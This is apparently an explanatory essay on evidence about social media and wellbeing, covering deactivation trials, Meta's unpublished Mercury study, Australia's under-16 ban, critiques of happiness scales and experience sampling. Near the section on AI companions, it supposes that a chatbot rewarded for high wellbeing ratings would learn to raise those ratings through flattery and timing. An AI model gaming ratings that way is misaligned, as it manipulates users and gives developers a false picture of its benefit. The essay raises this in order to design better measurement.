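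People asked to limit their social media use often ignore the limit. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* reports four experiments due to appear in *Clinical Psychological Science*. The first three included 644 iPhone users under 30, who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day. Researchers asked some of them to limit this, usually to 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Of the 346 people in the limited groups who supplied later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes a day in even one week. A fourth experiment, with 229 people, allowed an hour a day and added daily reminders. Only two people met the target every day, and the limited group did not use social media significantly less than the controls.

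None of the four experiments improved wellbeing, but they mainly tested the effect of being asked to cut down. If leaving raises wellbeing by 0.06 SD and one in ten of the people asked leaves, the average gain is 0.006 SD, which no trial of this size could detect. Motivation may matter too. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study in which a one-hour limit reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety.

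*Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, now under way, in which people in 23 countries are to reduce their use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants planned in total. *Nature* has provisionally accepted the paper based on its methods, which should prevent the journal from favouring a striking result. Data collection was due to run throughout 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. The team has withheld its pilot results because it wants other people to predict the outcome. With equal groups, 8,000 people are enough to detect an average effect of about 0.06 SD. Each country would supply only about 350 of them, enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 SD, so the trial may reveal broad differences between regions but little about any one country.

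### Project Mercury

Court filings reported in November 2025 described another deactivation study, which Meta had not published. According to The Express Tribune (2025), Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a project code-named Mercury. Internal documents said people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs say Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company.

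Some staff disagreed with that explanation. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes an unnamed researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts that Fast Company describes, he said the flaw was that the study failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people feel what they expect to feel.

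This is a serious objection to a one-week study. Powers Health's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025) reports the same criticism of a different study, in which volunteers took a week's break without randomization. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson said the volunteers would have known how they were expected to behave and had probably changed their answers to match. But the 2020 trials gave the control group its own week off partly to reduce such effects, and people who left Facebook for longer still reported feeling better. That makes the direction of Mercury's result more plausible, but the news reports give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects.

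The plaintiffs' account also doesn't easily explain why Meta, if it wanted no more evidence, was a partner in the two larger trials that autumn. But those trials were mainly about politics, with mood as a secondary outcome, and Meta had agreed in advance that it could not block publication. It had made no such public commitment about Mercury. If a company can end an experiment after seeing the results, it can keep an unfavourable measure hidden without altering any responses.

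### One person leaving and everyone leaving

In all these trials, almost everybody the participants knew stayed on social media. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that the results therefore cannot settle whether the mass adoption of social media harmed teenagers. Felton distinguishes two effects on a person's wellbeing, each averaged over the population:

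Effect of leaving alone = wellbeing if only this person leaves − wellbeing if nobody leaves

Effect of a general exit = wellbeing if everyone leaves − wellbeing if nobody leaves

The two can differ because other people's use affects those who leave. Friends may still show them posts. If scrolling makes those friends anxious, their anxiety can spread to the people who left. Someone who leaves alone may miss invitations and have fewer chances to meet people whose social lives have moved online. News outlets may also publish gloomier stories because these get shared more on social media, and people who have left still read them.

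Suppose, with invented numbers, that using an app lowers a student's wellbeing by 0.05 SD, and having schoolmates who all use it lowers it by another 0.10 SD. A student who leaves alone gains 0.05 SD, but she would gain 0.15 SD if the whole school left. Suppose leaving alone also lowers her wellbeing by 0.08 SD because she misses invitations. In an ordinary trial, leaving would appear to make students worse off by 0.03 SD, even though they would gain 0.15 SD by leaving together.

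The argument doesn't show that the collective effect is harmful. People who never open Facebook may benefit from news and invitations that their friends find there, in which case everyone leaving could be worse than the trials suggest. Felton doesn't endorse the view that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, but argues that the small effects in these trials are weak evidence against it. Felton adds that quitting for a few weeks may not undo the effects of years of use. For example, people could keep comparing themselves with others after they leave.

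Allcott and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to a collective test, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin's research on Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Because whole colleges gained access at different times, the comparison captured some of students' effects on one another. Access worsened mental health by 0.085 SD, about 40% more than the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020. The figures are not directly comparable because Facebook had no news feed during its college rollout, but the gap is modest.

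Felton recommends randomizing whole groups, such as schools. This requires more participants because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of students per school and *r* is the share of variation in wellbeing that lies between schools. With 100 students per school and *r* = 0.02, the multiplier is about 3. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would take about 13,000 students, or 130 schools, in each arm of the experiment, and most of the students assigned to quit social media would have to stay off it.

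### Australia's under-16 ban

Australia has tried something like a general exit for people under 16. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop them from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, compares surveys of 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the ban and about three months after it began. Children's wellbeing, distress, self-esteem and sleep were unchanged.

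However, the share of children with an account on a restricted platform had fallen only from 52.4% to 42.1%. When eSafety asked those who still had accounts why, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. If losing an account helped a child as much as leaving Facebook helped adults in 2020, a fall of about ten percentage points would raise the average by 0.006 SD. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take more than 400,000 people in each of two groups. The survey also had no comparison group of children outside the ban, and its first wave fell around the end of the school year, when moods may differ anyway.

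The ban may have changed what children believe about their peers before it affected their accounts. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. An experiment on scattered individuals would be very unlikely to produce this shift in beliefs. Publicity about the ban could also explain the shift, but if the shift lasts, children may lose less socially by leaving.

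In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and found that over 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. They compared adolescents just below the age limit with those just above it and found no clear difference in use. They had planned the study to detect differences of about half a standard deviation in time spent, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. The method would also be a poor test of collective effects on wellbeing, because 15- and 16-year-olds often share friends. If those friends leave a platform, both age groups are affected, and comparing them cancels out part of the effect.

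One expert told the Science Media Centre that it was too early to call the policy a failure and that the key question was whether outcomes such as mental health and sleep improve. eSafety plans further surveys through the end of 2027. Unless many more children lose their accounts, these surveys will provide better evidence about enforcement than about how children live without social media.

### A check on a product, not a way to rank posts

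A deactivation trial produces one number for an entire product over several weeks, so a recommender cannot use it to choose which posts to show. Suppose a Facebook user sees 200 posts a day, or 7,000 in five weeks. If a loss of 0.06 SD were spread evenly across those posts, each would account for less than 0.00001 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take over 200 billion people per group, about 25 times the world's population. The loss is also unlikely to be even. A feed with many helpful posts and a few seriously harmful ones could produce the same total as a feed full of slightly bad ones.

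The trials are better suited to checking whether a product as a whole benefits its users. Each year, a platform could pay a small random group of users to leave and track how much better or worse they feel. Creators would find this measure hard to manipulate, and a ranking system not trained on it could not learn to exploit it. The measure could still mislead because it depends on what people do instead. If TikTok got worse, leaving Facebook for TikTok would help less, and Facebook would appear to have improved.

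The company could also raise its score by making people feel worse when they leave. The 2020 participants kept access to Messenger and WhatsApp, so they could continue their conversations after leaving Facebook. If Meta had tied private messages and event invitations more closely to the feed, people who left might have felt lonelier, and the measured benefit of leaving would have shrunk even though the posts were no better.

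## The dispute over wellbeing scales

The 2020 deactivation trials averaged people's answers about how often they feel happy. Averaging assumes that the step from "sometimes" to "often" is as large as the step from "often" to "all of the time", and that two people who both answer "often" are about equally happy. Economists have long disputed both assumptions, and the dispute matters most when the effect is as small as 0.06 SD.

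### How stretching a scale reverses a ranking

Suppose a platform randomly assigns users to one of three versions of its feed, then asks them whether they are "not too happy" (scored 0), "pretty happy" (1) or "very happy" (2). The percentages are invented.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Feed B | 25 | 45 | 30 | 1.05 |
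| Feed C | 23 | 53 | 24 | 1.01 |

Feed B beats feed A, but it has more people at both ends of the scale, so its lead depends on how far apart the answers really are:

B's lead over A = 0.10 × upper gap − 0.05 × lower gap

With both gaps equal to 1, the lead is 0.05. Feed A wins if the lower gap is more than twice the upper one, as it could be if "not too happy" covers misery and "very happy" is only slightly better than "pretty happy". Feed C's lead disappears sooner, once the lower gap is a third larger than the upper one.

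The economists Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that a ranking can reverse even without this trade-off. In a 2016 draft, they compare group A, whose answers match those of feed A's users, with group B, which is 19% "not too happy", 53% "pretty happy" and 28% "very happy". Group B has fewer people at the bottom and more at the top, so its average score is higher whatever the gaps between the three answers.

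But people who give the same answer are not all equally happy. Bond and Lang therefore treat each answer as a range on a continuous scale, with "pretty happy" running from 0 to 1, and assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. The percentages then determine each group's curve, with an average of 0.50 and an SD of 0.59 for group A, and an average of 0.60 and an SD of 0.68 for group B. Because group B is more spread out, its unhappiest members are less happy than group A's, even though its average is higher.

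Stretching the bottom of the scale gives those members more weight. One way to do this is to replace each happiness level *x* with −e^(−*cx*), which keeps everyone in the same order. If *m* is a group's original average and *s* its SD, the new average is

−e^(−*cm* + *c*²*s*²/2)

At *c* = 2, group A averages −0.745 and group B −0.768, so group A is now happier. Group A is happier at any *c* above about 1.75.

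This stretch is strong, since each unit counts 7.4 times as much as the one above it. Bond and Lang would answer that happiness has no natural units, so it can't be ruled out from the data. Whenever two such bell curves differ in spread, some stretch will reverse the ranking, and in large samples the estimated spreads almost never match exactly. In the published paper, they reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone misreporting their feelings, and would hold even if everybody used the same cut-offs. It doesn't apply to medians, since stretching a scale leaves the same person in the middle. But the middle person is "pretty happy" in every group above, so comparing median answers wouldn't distinguish the groups.

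### How evenly people space the points

How much this objection matters depends on how people use scales. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked 1,127 British and American adults to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to place the 11 numbers along a line so that the distances matched what they had meant. The researchers measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between adjacent numbers by its largest possible value. This index is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale.

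After Kaiser and Lepinteur excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks and corrected for lack of effort, the average was 0.17. About 36% of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17. One of these compared people's ratings of how tall they were with their actual height.

With only two gaps, the index is the difference between them divided by their sum. Feed B's lead over feed A disappears when the index reaches 0.33, and feed C's when it reaches 0.14. An average from an 11-point scale is only a rough guide to a three-point scale, but it suggests that feed B's lead is fairly safe and feed C's is not.

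Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If they allowed any amount of stretching, they could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates. With the amount typical of their participants, they could reverse about 25% of the estimates, but almost none of the papers' main results that had been significant at the 5% level. Typical stretching could make about 85% of main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 insignificant, whereas 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant under any amount of stretching. These findings suggest that the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020 (p below 0.001) would stay significant, but the gain from leaving Instagram (p = 0.016) might not.

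Kaiser and Lepinteur call this non-linearity mild, which slightly understates it. On an 11-point scale, an index of 0.17 means that the standard deviation of the gaps is about half the average gap, and sliders left at random starting positions would give an index of only about 0.3. But the pattern of gaps varies from person to person with little relation to age, income or other traits, so much of the unevenness should cancel out in a group average. Clumsy slider placement also tends to raise the index. It is harder to know whether people can report how they used a scale at all, since someone faced with a row of numbers may space them evenly out of tidiness. Comparing people's ratings of their height with their actual height avoids that problem, but assumes that they rate their lives the same way.

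Stretching affects the relative size of effects more than their direction. Nine of the papers estimated how both unemployment and income relate to wellbeing. If all gaps between scale points are treated as equal, unemployment was associated with a drop of about 0.39 SD, and each unit of log income (roughly, multiplying income by 2.7) with a rise of 0.16 SD. With typical stretching, the average ratio of the two effects could range from 2 to 5. The claim that leaving Facebook improves mood is therefore safer than the claim that it has 22% of the effect of a psychological intervention.

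### Comparing one person's 7 with another's

Even if everyone spaced the numbers evenly, one person's 7 might be another's 8. *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) argues that people who want to be understood have good reason to use a scale the way they expect others to, and that equal steps are the natural choice. Plant also distinguishes noise from bias. If some people round up and others down at random, their errors cancel out in a large sample. Averages mislead only when a whole group, such as one country's population, tends to answer higher or lower than another group with the same feelings.

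This argument applies to careful respondents, but not everyone is careful. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few focal values on the scale, and that education predicts who does so. This biases estimates of how education and income relate to life satisfaction. In *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) draw on long interviews about how people choose their answers and conclude that researchers cannot take the numbers at face value.

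Researchers can check whether ratings are comparable by having everyone rate the same fictional person, described in a short vignette. If women rate the fictional life higher than men do, researchers adjust women's ratings of their own lives downwards. Plant cites a worldwide comparison in which this adjustment lowered women's average from 2.95 to 2.91, against 2.93 for men. The ranking reversed, but only because the two averages were already almost equal. People may also really disagree about how good the fictional life is. In one vignette, a 63-year-old widower has heart problems, little spare money and grandchildren who visit him regularly. About 30% of Germans thought he would be satisfied with his life and 20% thought he would be dissatisfied, perhaps because they valued different things.

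*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses 18 "calibration questions", each of which should have the same answer for everyone. Some are vignettes, and others leave less room for disagreement, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, people who gave higher numbers to these questions also tended to give higher numbers for their own wellbeing.

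The researchers describe each person's answering habits with two numbers, a "shifter" for how high their answers are overall and a "stretcher" for how widely they spread. Suppose an average respondent would rate three things 40, 60 and 80. Someone who answers five points higher around the middle and uses half the usual spread would rate them 55, 65 and 75. Adjusting for these habits brought people's ratings of their own height much closer to their height in feet and inches. The standardized coefficient linking the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

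Benjamin and colleagues estimate that differences in how people use the scale, together with random error, account for more than half of the variance in wellbeing answers. This inflates the standard deviation (SD), so effects measured in SDs come out too small by a factor of about 1.5. If that applied to the 2020 trials, the 0.06 SD gain from leaving Facebook would be about 0.09 SD when measured against people's actual differences in wellbeing. The true correction is probably smaller, because averaging three answers had already removed some of the error.

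### When a 7 changes its meaning

People may also change what they mean by "7 out of 10" as their lives change, which researchers call scale norming or rescaling. Someone who gets a better job may feel better but still answer 7 because her idea of a 10 has risen too, so her answers would hide a real gain. She might also keep answering 7 because she had got used to the job and felt no better, in which case her answers would be accurate.

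Americans' average happiness ratings have risen little since the 1950s despite large increases in income. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) corrects these ratings for rescaling, using old surveys in which people rated their past lives as well as their present ones. It finds that wellbeing had risen substantially by the early 2000s. But the correction relies on memory, which can be unreliable. *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020), a study of more than 50,000 Europeans, finds that people tend to understate how happy they used to be, which could make life seem to have improved when it had not.

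Plant thinks most apparent adaptation is real because people's ratings recover fully after bereavement but only partly after they lose a job or become disabled, whereas a general habit of rescaling should affect all three. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) weakens this argument. Unemployment and widowhood appeared to change people's use of the scale the most, so some of the recovery after a spouse's death may reflect a lower standard for a good life. But Plant notes that no effect changed sign even when Kaiser attributed every mismatch between people's memories and their earlier answers to rescaling.

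Experiments avoid some of these problems. Each person's answer can be written as

answer = *a* + *b* × wellbeing

where *a* reflects how high the person's answers run and *b* how widely they spread. Random assignment gives the groups the same *a* and *b* on average at the start, so a generous rater is as likely to end up in one group as in the other. If the treatment leaves these habits alone, the difference between the groups reflects a change in wellbeing, although, as Benjamin and colleagues point out, people who use more of the scale count for more. If the treatment raises *a*, the whole increase appears as an improvement in wellbeing, and no sample is large enough to remove it.

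The average gain in the 2020 trials would also have appeared if nobody felt happier but about 4 in 100 people set a lower bar for saying they were happy "often". Leaving social media could plausibly lower the bar, because people who see fewer of their friends' holidays and promotions may expect less from their own lives. If they also feel less envy, that part of the gain is real, but the trials cannot separate it from the effect of a lower bar.

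Researchers could test for this by adding calibration questions at the end of a trial, asking people who had left Facebook and people who had stayed to rate the same fictional life. If those who had left rated it higher, their standards might have changed. Calibration questions about the shade of circles would be less useful here. Benjamin and colleagues found that only about three fifths of the differences in scale use carried over from one kind of question to another, and someone can become more lenient when rating lives without seeing shades of grey differently.

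### Choosing between mood, life satisfaction and symptoms

Wellbeing measures differ in their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of random error. Adding questions helps because their errors partly cancel out. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, nine similar questions with unrelated errors have a combined reliability of

9 × 0.5 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 0.9

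Random error shrinks an effect measured in SD to its true size multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability. A true effect of 0.06 SD would appear as 0.042 SD with the single question, which would take about 8,700 people per group to detect. With all nine questions it would appear as 0.057 SD and take about 4,800 per group.

| Measure | Period covered | Random error in one score | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
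|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mood question | The moment, or up to a few weeks | Large, unless researchers average many reports | A spoiled evening | Slow losses, such as neglected friendships |
| Life satisfaction question | "Nowadays" | Fairly large | Major events, such as losing a job | Small changes to a feed |
| PHQ-9 or GAD-7 | Two weeks | Smaller, because each adds up seven to nine answers | Changes in people who have symptoms | Improvement in people who have none |

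The longer questionnaires are better only if the treatment affects most of what they ask about. A feed that makes people envious might not change their appetite, which is one of the nine items on the PHQ-9. Including unaffected items would dilute the measured effect. People who score 0 at the start also have no room to improve. But symptom questionnaires ask on how many days a problem occurred, so their answers are less open to reinterpretation than a rating of life as a whole. The dispute about spacing still applies to them, since adding up the items treats the step from "not at all" to "several days" as equal to the step from "more than half the days" to "nearly every day".

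Differences in scale use can also affect some measures more than others. When Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the relationship between life satisfaction and demographic traits barely changed, but several of the relationships between anxiety and those traits did. Finding the same effect on mood, satisfaction and symptoms is therefore stronger evidence than finding it on only one of them, because a single quirk of scale use is unlikely to distort all three in the same way.

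### Small differences between feeds

A platform with millions of users could detect a difference of 0.01 SD between two feeds with a p-value far below 0.001. That would make the result robust to stretching in most cases, but would not rule out scale norming. On a 0–10 scale with an SD of 2 points, 0.01 SD is 0.02 points, or two people in every 100 answering one point higher. A new feed could easily cause a shift that small by changing whom users compare themselves with. A difference of 0.3 SD, or 60 people in every 100 answering one point higher, would be much harder to attribute to scale norming.

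The platform can check for stretching by comparing the feeds at every cut-off. If the new feed has a larger share of users scoring at least 1, at least 2 and so on up to 10, it stays ahead however the answers are spaced. Comparisons between groups of users need more caution because the groups may use the scale differently. For example, young women showed a larger gain from leaving Instagram in 2020 than other people did. If they also used more of the scale, some of that difference would appear even if both groups benefited equally.

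### A system that talks to its users

A recommender can influence what users count as a good life only through the posts it shows, but an AI companion can also discuss it with them. If a user says her week was a 5, the companion might reply that most people her age feel lonely and that she is coping well. This could comfort her, or it could merely persuade her to rate the same week a 7. Conversely, a companion that helped someone recognize his worry as anxiety might raise his GAD-7 anxiety score while doing him good.

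None of these studies tested a chatbot, so the size of such effects is unknown. But a conversation can influence the answer in several ways. People tend to report more happiness in front of someone than in private, and users may do the same out of politeness to a companion they like. The companion could also ask right after a joke or a compliment. If its developer rewarded it for high wellbeing ratings, training would favour whatever phrasing and timing raised them, whether or not users' lives improved.

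An independent survey, sent some days after a conversation and kept out of the companion's training, would remove the bias that comes from users being polite to the companion and from the companion asking at a good moment. It would not correct for a change in users' standards, such as what they count as a 7. To detect that change, the developer would need to randomly assign people to use the companion or not, and have both groups rate the same fictional lives as well as their own. Even then, a companion that had spent months discussing what makes a good life might have changed what its users value, and the developer could not tell from their ratings of the fictional lives whether they had become wiser or just easier to please.

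## Experience sampling of social media users

A person reporting how happy she has been over the past four weeks has to remember them, weigh the good days against the bad and pick a point on a scale. Experience sampling removes most of the first two steps, because its questions cover only the present or the very recent past. She still has to pick a point on a scale, but researchers can compare her answers with others she gave that week, so her idea of a 7 has had little time to change between them.

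### From prompts to an estimate

*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) used a typical design. The researchers texted each participant a survey link five times a day for a week, at random times between 9 am and 10 pm, at least two hours apart. The links expired after 40 minutes, so nobody could fill in a whole day's surveys at bedtime. Each survey began by asking whether the person had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes. People who said yes described what they had done there and why, while the others got filler questions so that saying no didn't shorten the survey. Everyone then rated their emotions.

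The answers contain two kinds of comparison, which can give very different results. Here are two invented users, who rate their mood from 0 to 10:

| | Prompts with Twitter use | Mood after use | Mood otherwise | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.36 |
| Ben | 60% | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.98 |

Ana and Ben both feel 0.2 points worse after using Twitter. But Ben uses it 40 percentage points more often than Ana and is 1.38 points less happy on average. Comparing the two would imply a drop of 3.45 points between never using Twitter and always using it, which is 17 times the change within either person. The larger difference may arise because Ben hates his job. Researchers therefore enter use into their model both as each person's average for the week and as the deviation from that average at each prompt. The estimate for the deviation gives the change within a person.

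They also include the previous prompt, in what statisticians call a lagged model:

mood now = usual level + *a* × previous mood + *b* × use now + *c* × previous use + error

The effect of interest is *b*, which researchers can let vary from person to person. Someone who was miserable at noon is probably still a bit miserable at three, and may be on Twitter for that reason. Including her noon mood in the model removes much of this confounding, but not the confounding from an argument with her boss at half past two.

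### Mood, outrage and belonging on Twitter

In the spring of 2021, before Twitter became X, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues recruited Americans who used it at least twice a week. After dropping people who failed attention checks or answered fewer than nine surveys, they had 252 participants and 6,218 answers. Two thirds of the participants were liberals. Participants reported using Twitter in about 27% of surveys. They had scrolled down the feed on 74% of those occasions and tweeted or retweeted on 18%.

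| Outcome | Change within a person with Twitter use (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | +0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Outrage | +0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Belonging to an online community | +0.11 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Political polarization | +0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Anxiety | +0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Wellbeing | −0.10 | −0.15 to −0.04 |

The wellbeing score is the average of two positive emotions minus the average of four negative ones, including anger. Anger is also one of the three emotions in the outrage score, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. Heavier users were lonelier than lighter users, but people did not become lonelier when they used Twitter.

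The researchers call the drop in wellbeing substantial because it was two thirds as large as the gain of 0.15 SD after talking to someone in person. But the interval for that gain runs from 0.02 to 0.28 SD, so the drop could be anywhere from about a third as large as the gain to five times as large. The drop's effect on average mood may be a more useful measure. If the drop lasted only for the half hour the survey asked about, and happened 27% of the time, it would lower average mood by about 0.03 SD.

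Results also varied by type of use. Scrolling predicted lower wellbeing (−0.08 SD), as the theory of passive use behind Facebook's 2018 metric implies. Replying to tweets predicted more belonging (+0.23), as did looking at profiles or trending topics (+0.15 each). Looking for information predicted more outrage (+0.14). The largest drop in wellbeing (−0.25) came when people used Twitter "to distract myself from stressful events", but these people had presumably just had a stressful event, which may itself explain the drop.

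These finer results are also less certain. The study estimated how eight behaviours and five motives related to four outcomes, both between and within people, which gives 104 possible associations. About five would be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold, and the researchers report 11. They dropped their preregistered hypotheses after seeing the data to explore more broadly, and say they no longer consider the study preregistered. The pattern by type of use therefore needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

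Participants chose when to use Twitter, so the main results don't prove that using it had an effect. The paper's abstract describes changes over the 30 minutes after use, but the questions about Twitter and about emotions covered the same 30 minutes, so someone may have become angry before opening Twitter. The results could also understate how much Twitter upsets people, as the researchers point out, because those it upset most may already have left.

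### Sorting adolescents into helped and harmed

Many of the participants felt better when they used Twitter, and personality, age and gender did not explain which ones. Researchers in the Netherlands have focused on such differences. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) sent 63 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds six prompts a day for a week and collected 2,155 answers. On average, the adolescents were neither clearly happier nor clearly less happy after using social media. But separate estimates for each adolescent showed that 46% felt better after passive use, 10% felt worse and 44% felt about the same (a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10).

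This looks much more positive than the result for scrolling on Twitter, but the apps were different. Passive use here included WhatsApp, where it was associated with greater happiness on average and presumably meant reading messages from people the adolescents knew.

The individual estimates are very noisy because each adolescent gave only about 34 answers. If passive use had the same correlation with happiness for all of them, 0.10, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.18, and chance alone would put 50% of the adolescents in the "better" group, 13% in the "worse" group and 37% in between. Those shares are close to the reported ones. However, instead of raw correlations, Beyens and colleagues used a model that pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and it fitted the data significantly better when they let the effect vary from person to person. The adolescents probably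 did differ, but 34 answers each are too few to count how many were better or worse off.

Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media*, criticize this kind of sorting. They argue that people always vary to some degree, and that counting individual estimates describes the 63 people in a sample and not adolescents in general. They would instead estimate a "heterogeneity interval", the range that should contain the true effects for 95% of the population. For their example they take another result from the Dutch study, in which each extra five minutes of passive Instagram use went with an average rise of 0.06 points on a seven-point happiness scale. The effects had an SD of 0.24 points across adolescents, so the interval is

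0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.24 = −0.41 to 0.53

On these figures, 22% of adolescents would differ from the average by more than 0.3 points, but only about 7 in 100,000 would gain or lose a full point. (The paper prints 0.00007%, which is a hundred times too small.) But a full point is a high threshold because it applies to every five minutes. If the effect grew in proportion to time, an adolescent at the bottom of the interval would lose a point in about 12 minutes. Johannes and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the SD of 0.24 as exact, although it is an estimate.

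Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (*Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*, 2024) reply that their later studies collected enough answers to tell real differences from noise. In one study, 387 adolescents each received 126 prompts over three weeks. The average effect of browsing on wellbeing was zero. The effect was below −0.05 for 20% of adolescents, above +0.05 for another 20%, and in between for the rest. It was significantly negative for only 5% and significantly positive for 3%. They consider the 5% a conservative estimate and extrapolate it to nearly four million young Americans.

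That seems too confident. An ordinary significance test would flag about 2.5% of people in each direction even if browsing affected nobody, so as many as half of the 5% could be false alarms. Valkenburg and colleagues also report that, in their experience, an effect must be at least 0.20 to reach significance for a person with fewer than 50 answers, and the 2020 study sent only 42 prompts.

*Diverse Platforms, Diverse Effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), the newest study in this line, lasted 100 days and examined three dimensions of mental health. It reports consistently negative effects for 60% of adolescents and a mixture of harm and benefit for another 13.6%. The share of adolescents harmed has gone from 10% to 20% to 60% in three studies by overlapping teams, though the studies differed in length, outcomes and apps. In the new study, TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative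 effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none. The 2020 study covered WhatsApp and Snapchat but not TikTok, which may account for some of the increase in the share harmed. The platform comparisons were exploratory, but they pool all participants' answers, so they should be less noisy than an estimate for one teenager.

### Adding phone logs

All of these estimates depend on people remembering what they did, even if only for the past half hour or hour. Over longer periods their memory is poor. *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age* (2026), a study of 18- to 24-year-olds, cites research in which 42% of people overestimated their time online and 26% underestimated it.

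*Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) paired prompts with automatic records of phone use. One sample of 225 people in Spain and two small samples of 17 and 13 in the Netherlands supplied nearly 12,000 reports in total. Because phone use was logged, the researchers could look separately at the hour before and the hour after each prompt, which the Twitter study could not do. People felt slightly worse and lonelier than usual after more phone use, especially on social media. They also used social media more in the hour after they felt lonelier than usual.

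The associations between social media use and loneliness were weak in both directions, with standardized coefficients from 0.00 to 0.08. The link from loneliness to later use still matters for interpreting earlier studies, because it can be mistaken for an effect of use on loneliness. People who were generally lonely also showed a stronger link between social media use and later loneliness. The logs show the order of events, but they can't rule out a common cause, such as a cancelled evening with friends that leaves someone both lonely and using social media.

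### Texts and the final survey in the 2018 Facebook trial

Random assignment addresses common causes of social media use and wellbeing, and one deactivation experiment combined it with experience sampling. In a 2018 trial, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and texted participants every day. They rotated three questions about current happiness, current loneliness and the main emotion of the past ten minutes. Participants answered 92% of the messages. The final survey asked about the past four weeks as a whole.

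| Outcome | Improvement from leaving Facebook (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Texts: happiness | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Texts: positive emotion | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Texts: less lonely | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Survey: happiness | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Survey: life satisfaction | 0.12 | below 0.01 |
| Survey: less depressed | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Survey: less anxious | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Survey: less lonely | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The effects of leaving Facebook on remembered and texted happiness are nearly the same size, and each has a standard error of 0.04 SD. Only one narrowly passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, but that is not good evidence that leaving improved how people remembered the month without improving the month itself. Even the 0.06 SD gap between the effects on texted happiness and life satisfaction is small enough to have arisen by chance. The loneliness results also show little change.

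Life satisfaction may really have risen more than mood. Someone who has taken up the piano again might judge her life better without feeling happier at a random moment. The final survey also asked about depression and anxiety, which the texts did not measure in the same way. In addition, people tend to give extra weight to the worst and most recent days when they look back. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

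The texts let Allcott and colleagues break the results down by week, which a single survey could not do. They found no steady rise or fall. If anything, the estimates were largest in the first week, which makes it less likely that the benefit needs a long break to appear. They also found no clear difference between messages that arrived at the time of day when a person used to be on Facebook most and messages that arrived at other times.

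When the researchers asked people who had spent four weeks away whether leaving had been good for them, about 80% said yes. The gain in happiness reported by text message was only 0.06 SD. These results can both be true if most people gained a little, but the first sounds far more impressive, so a company could make a product look very good or very bad by choosing which one to report.

### Mood as a ranking signal

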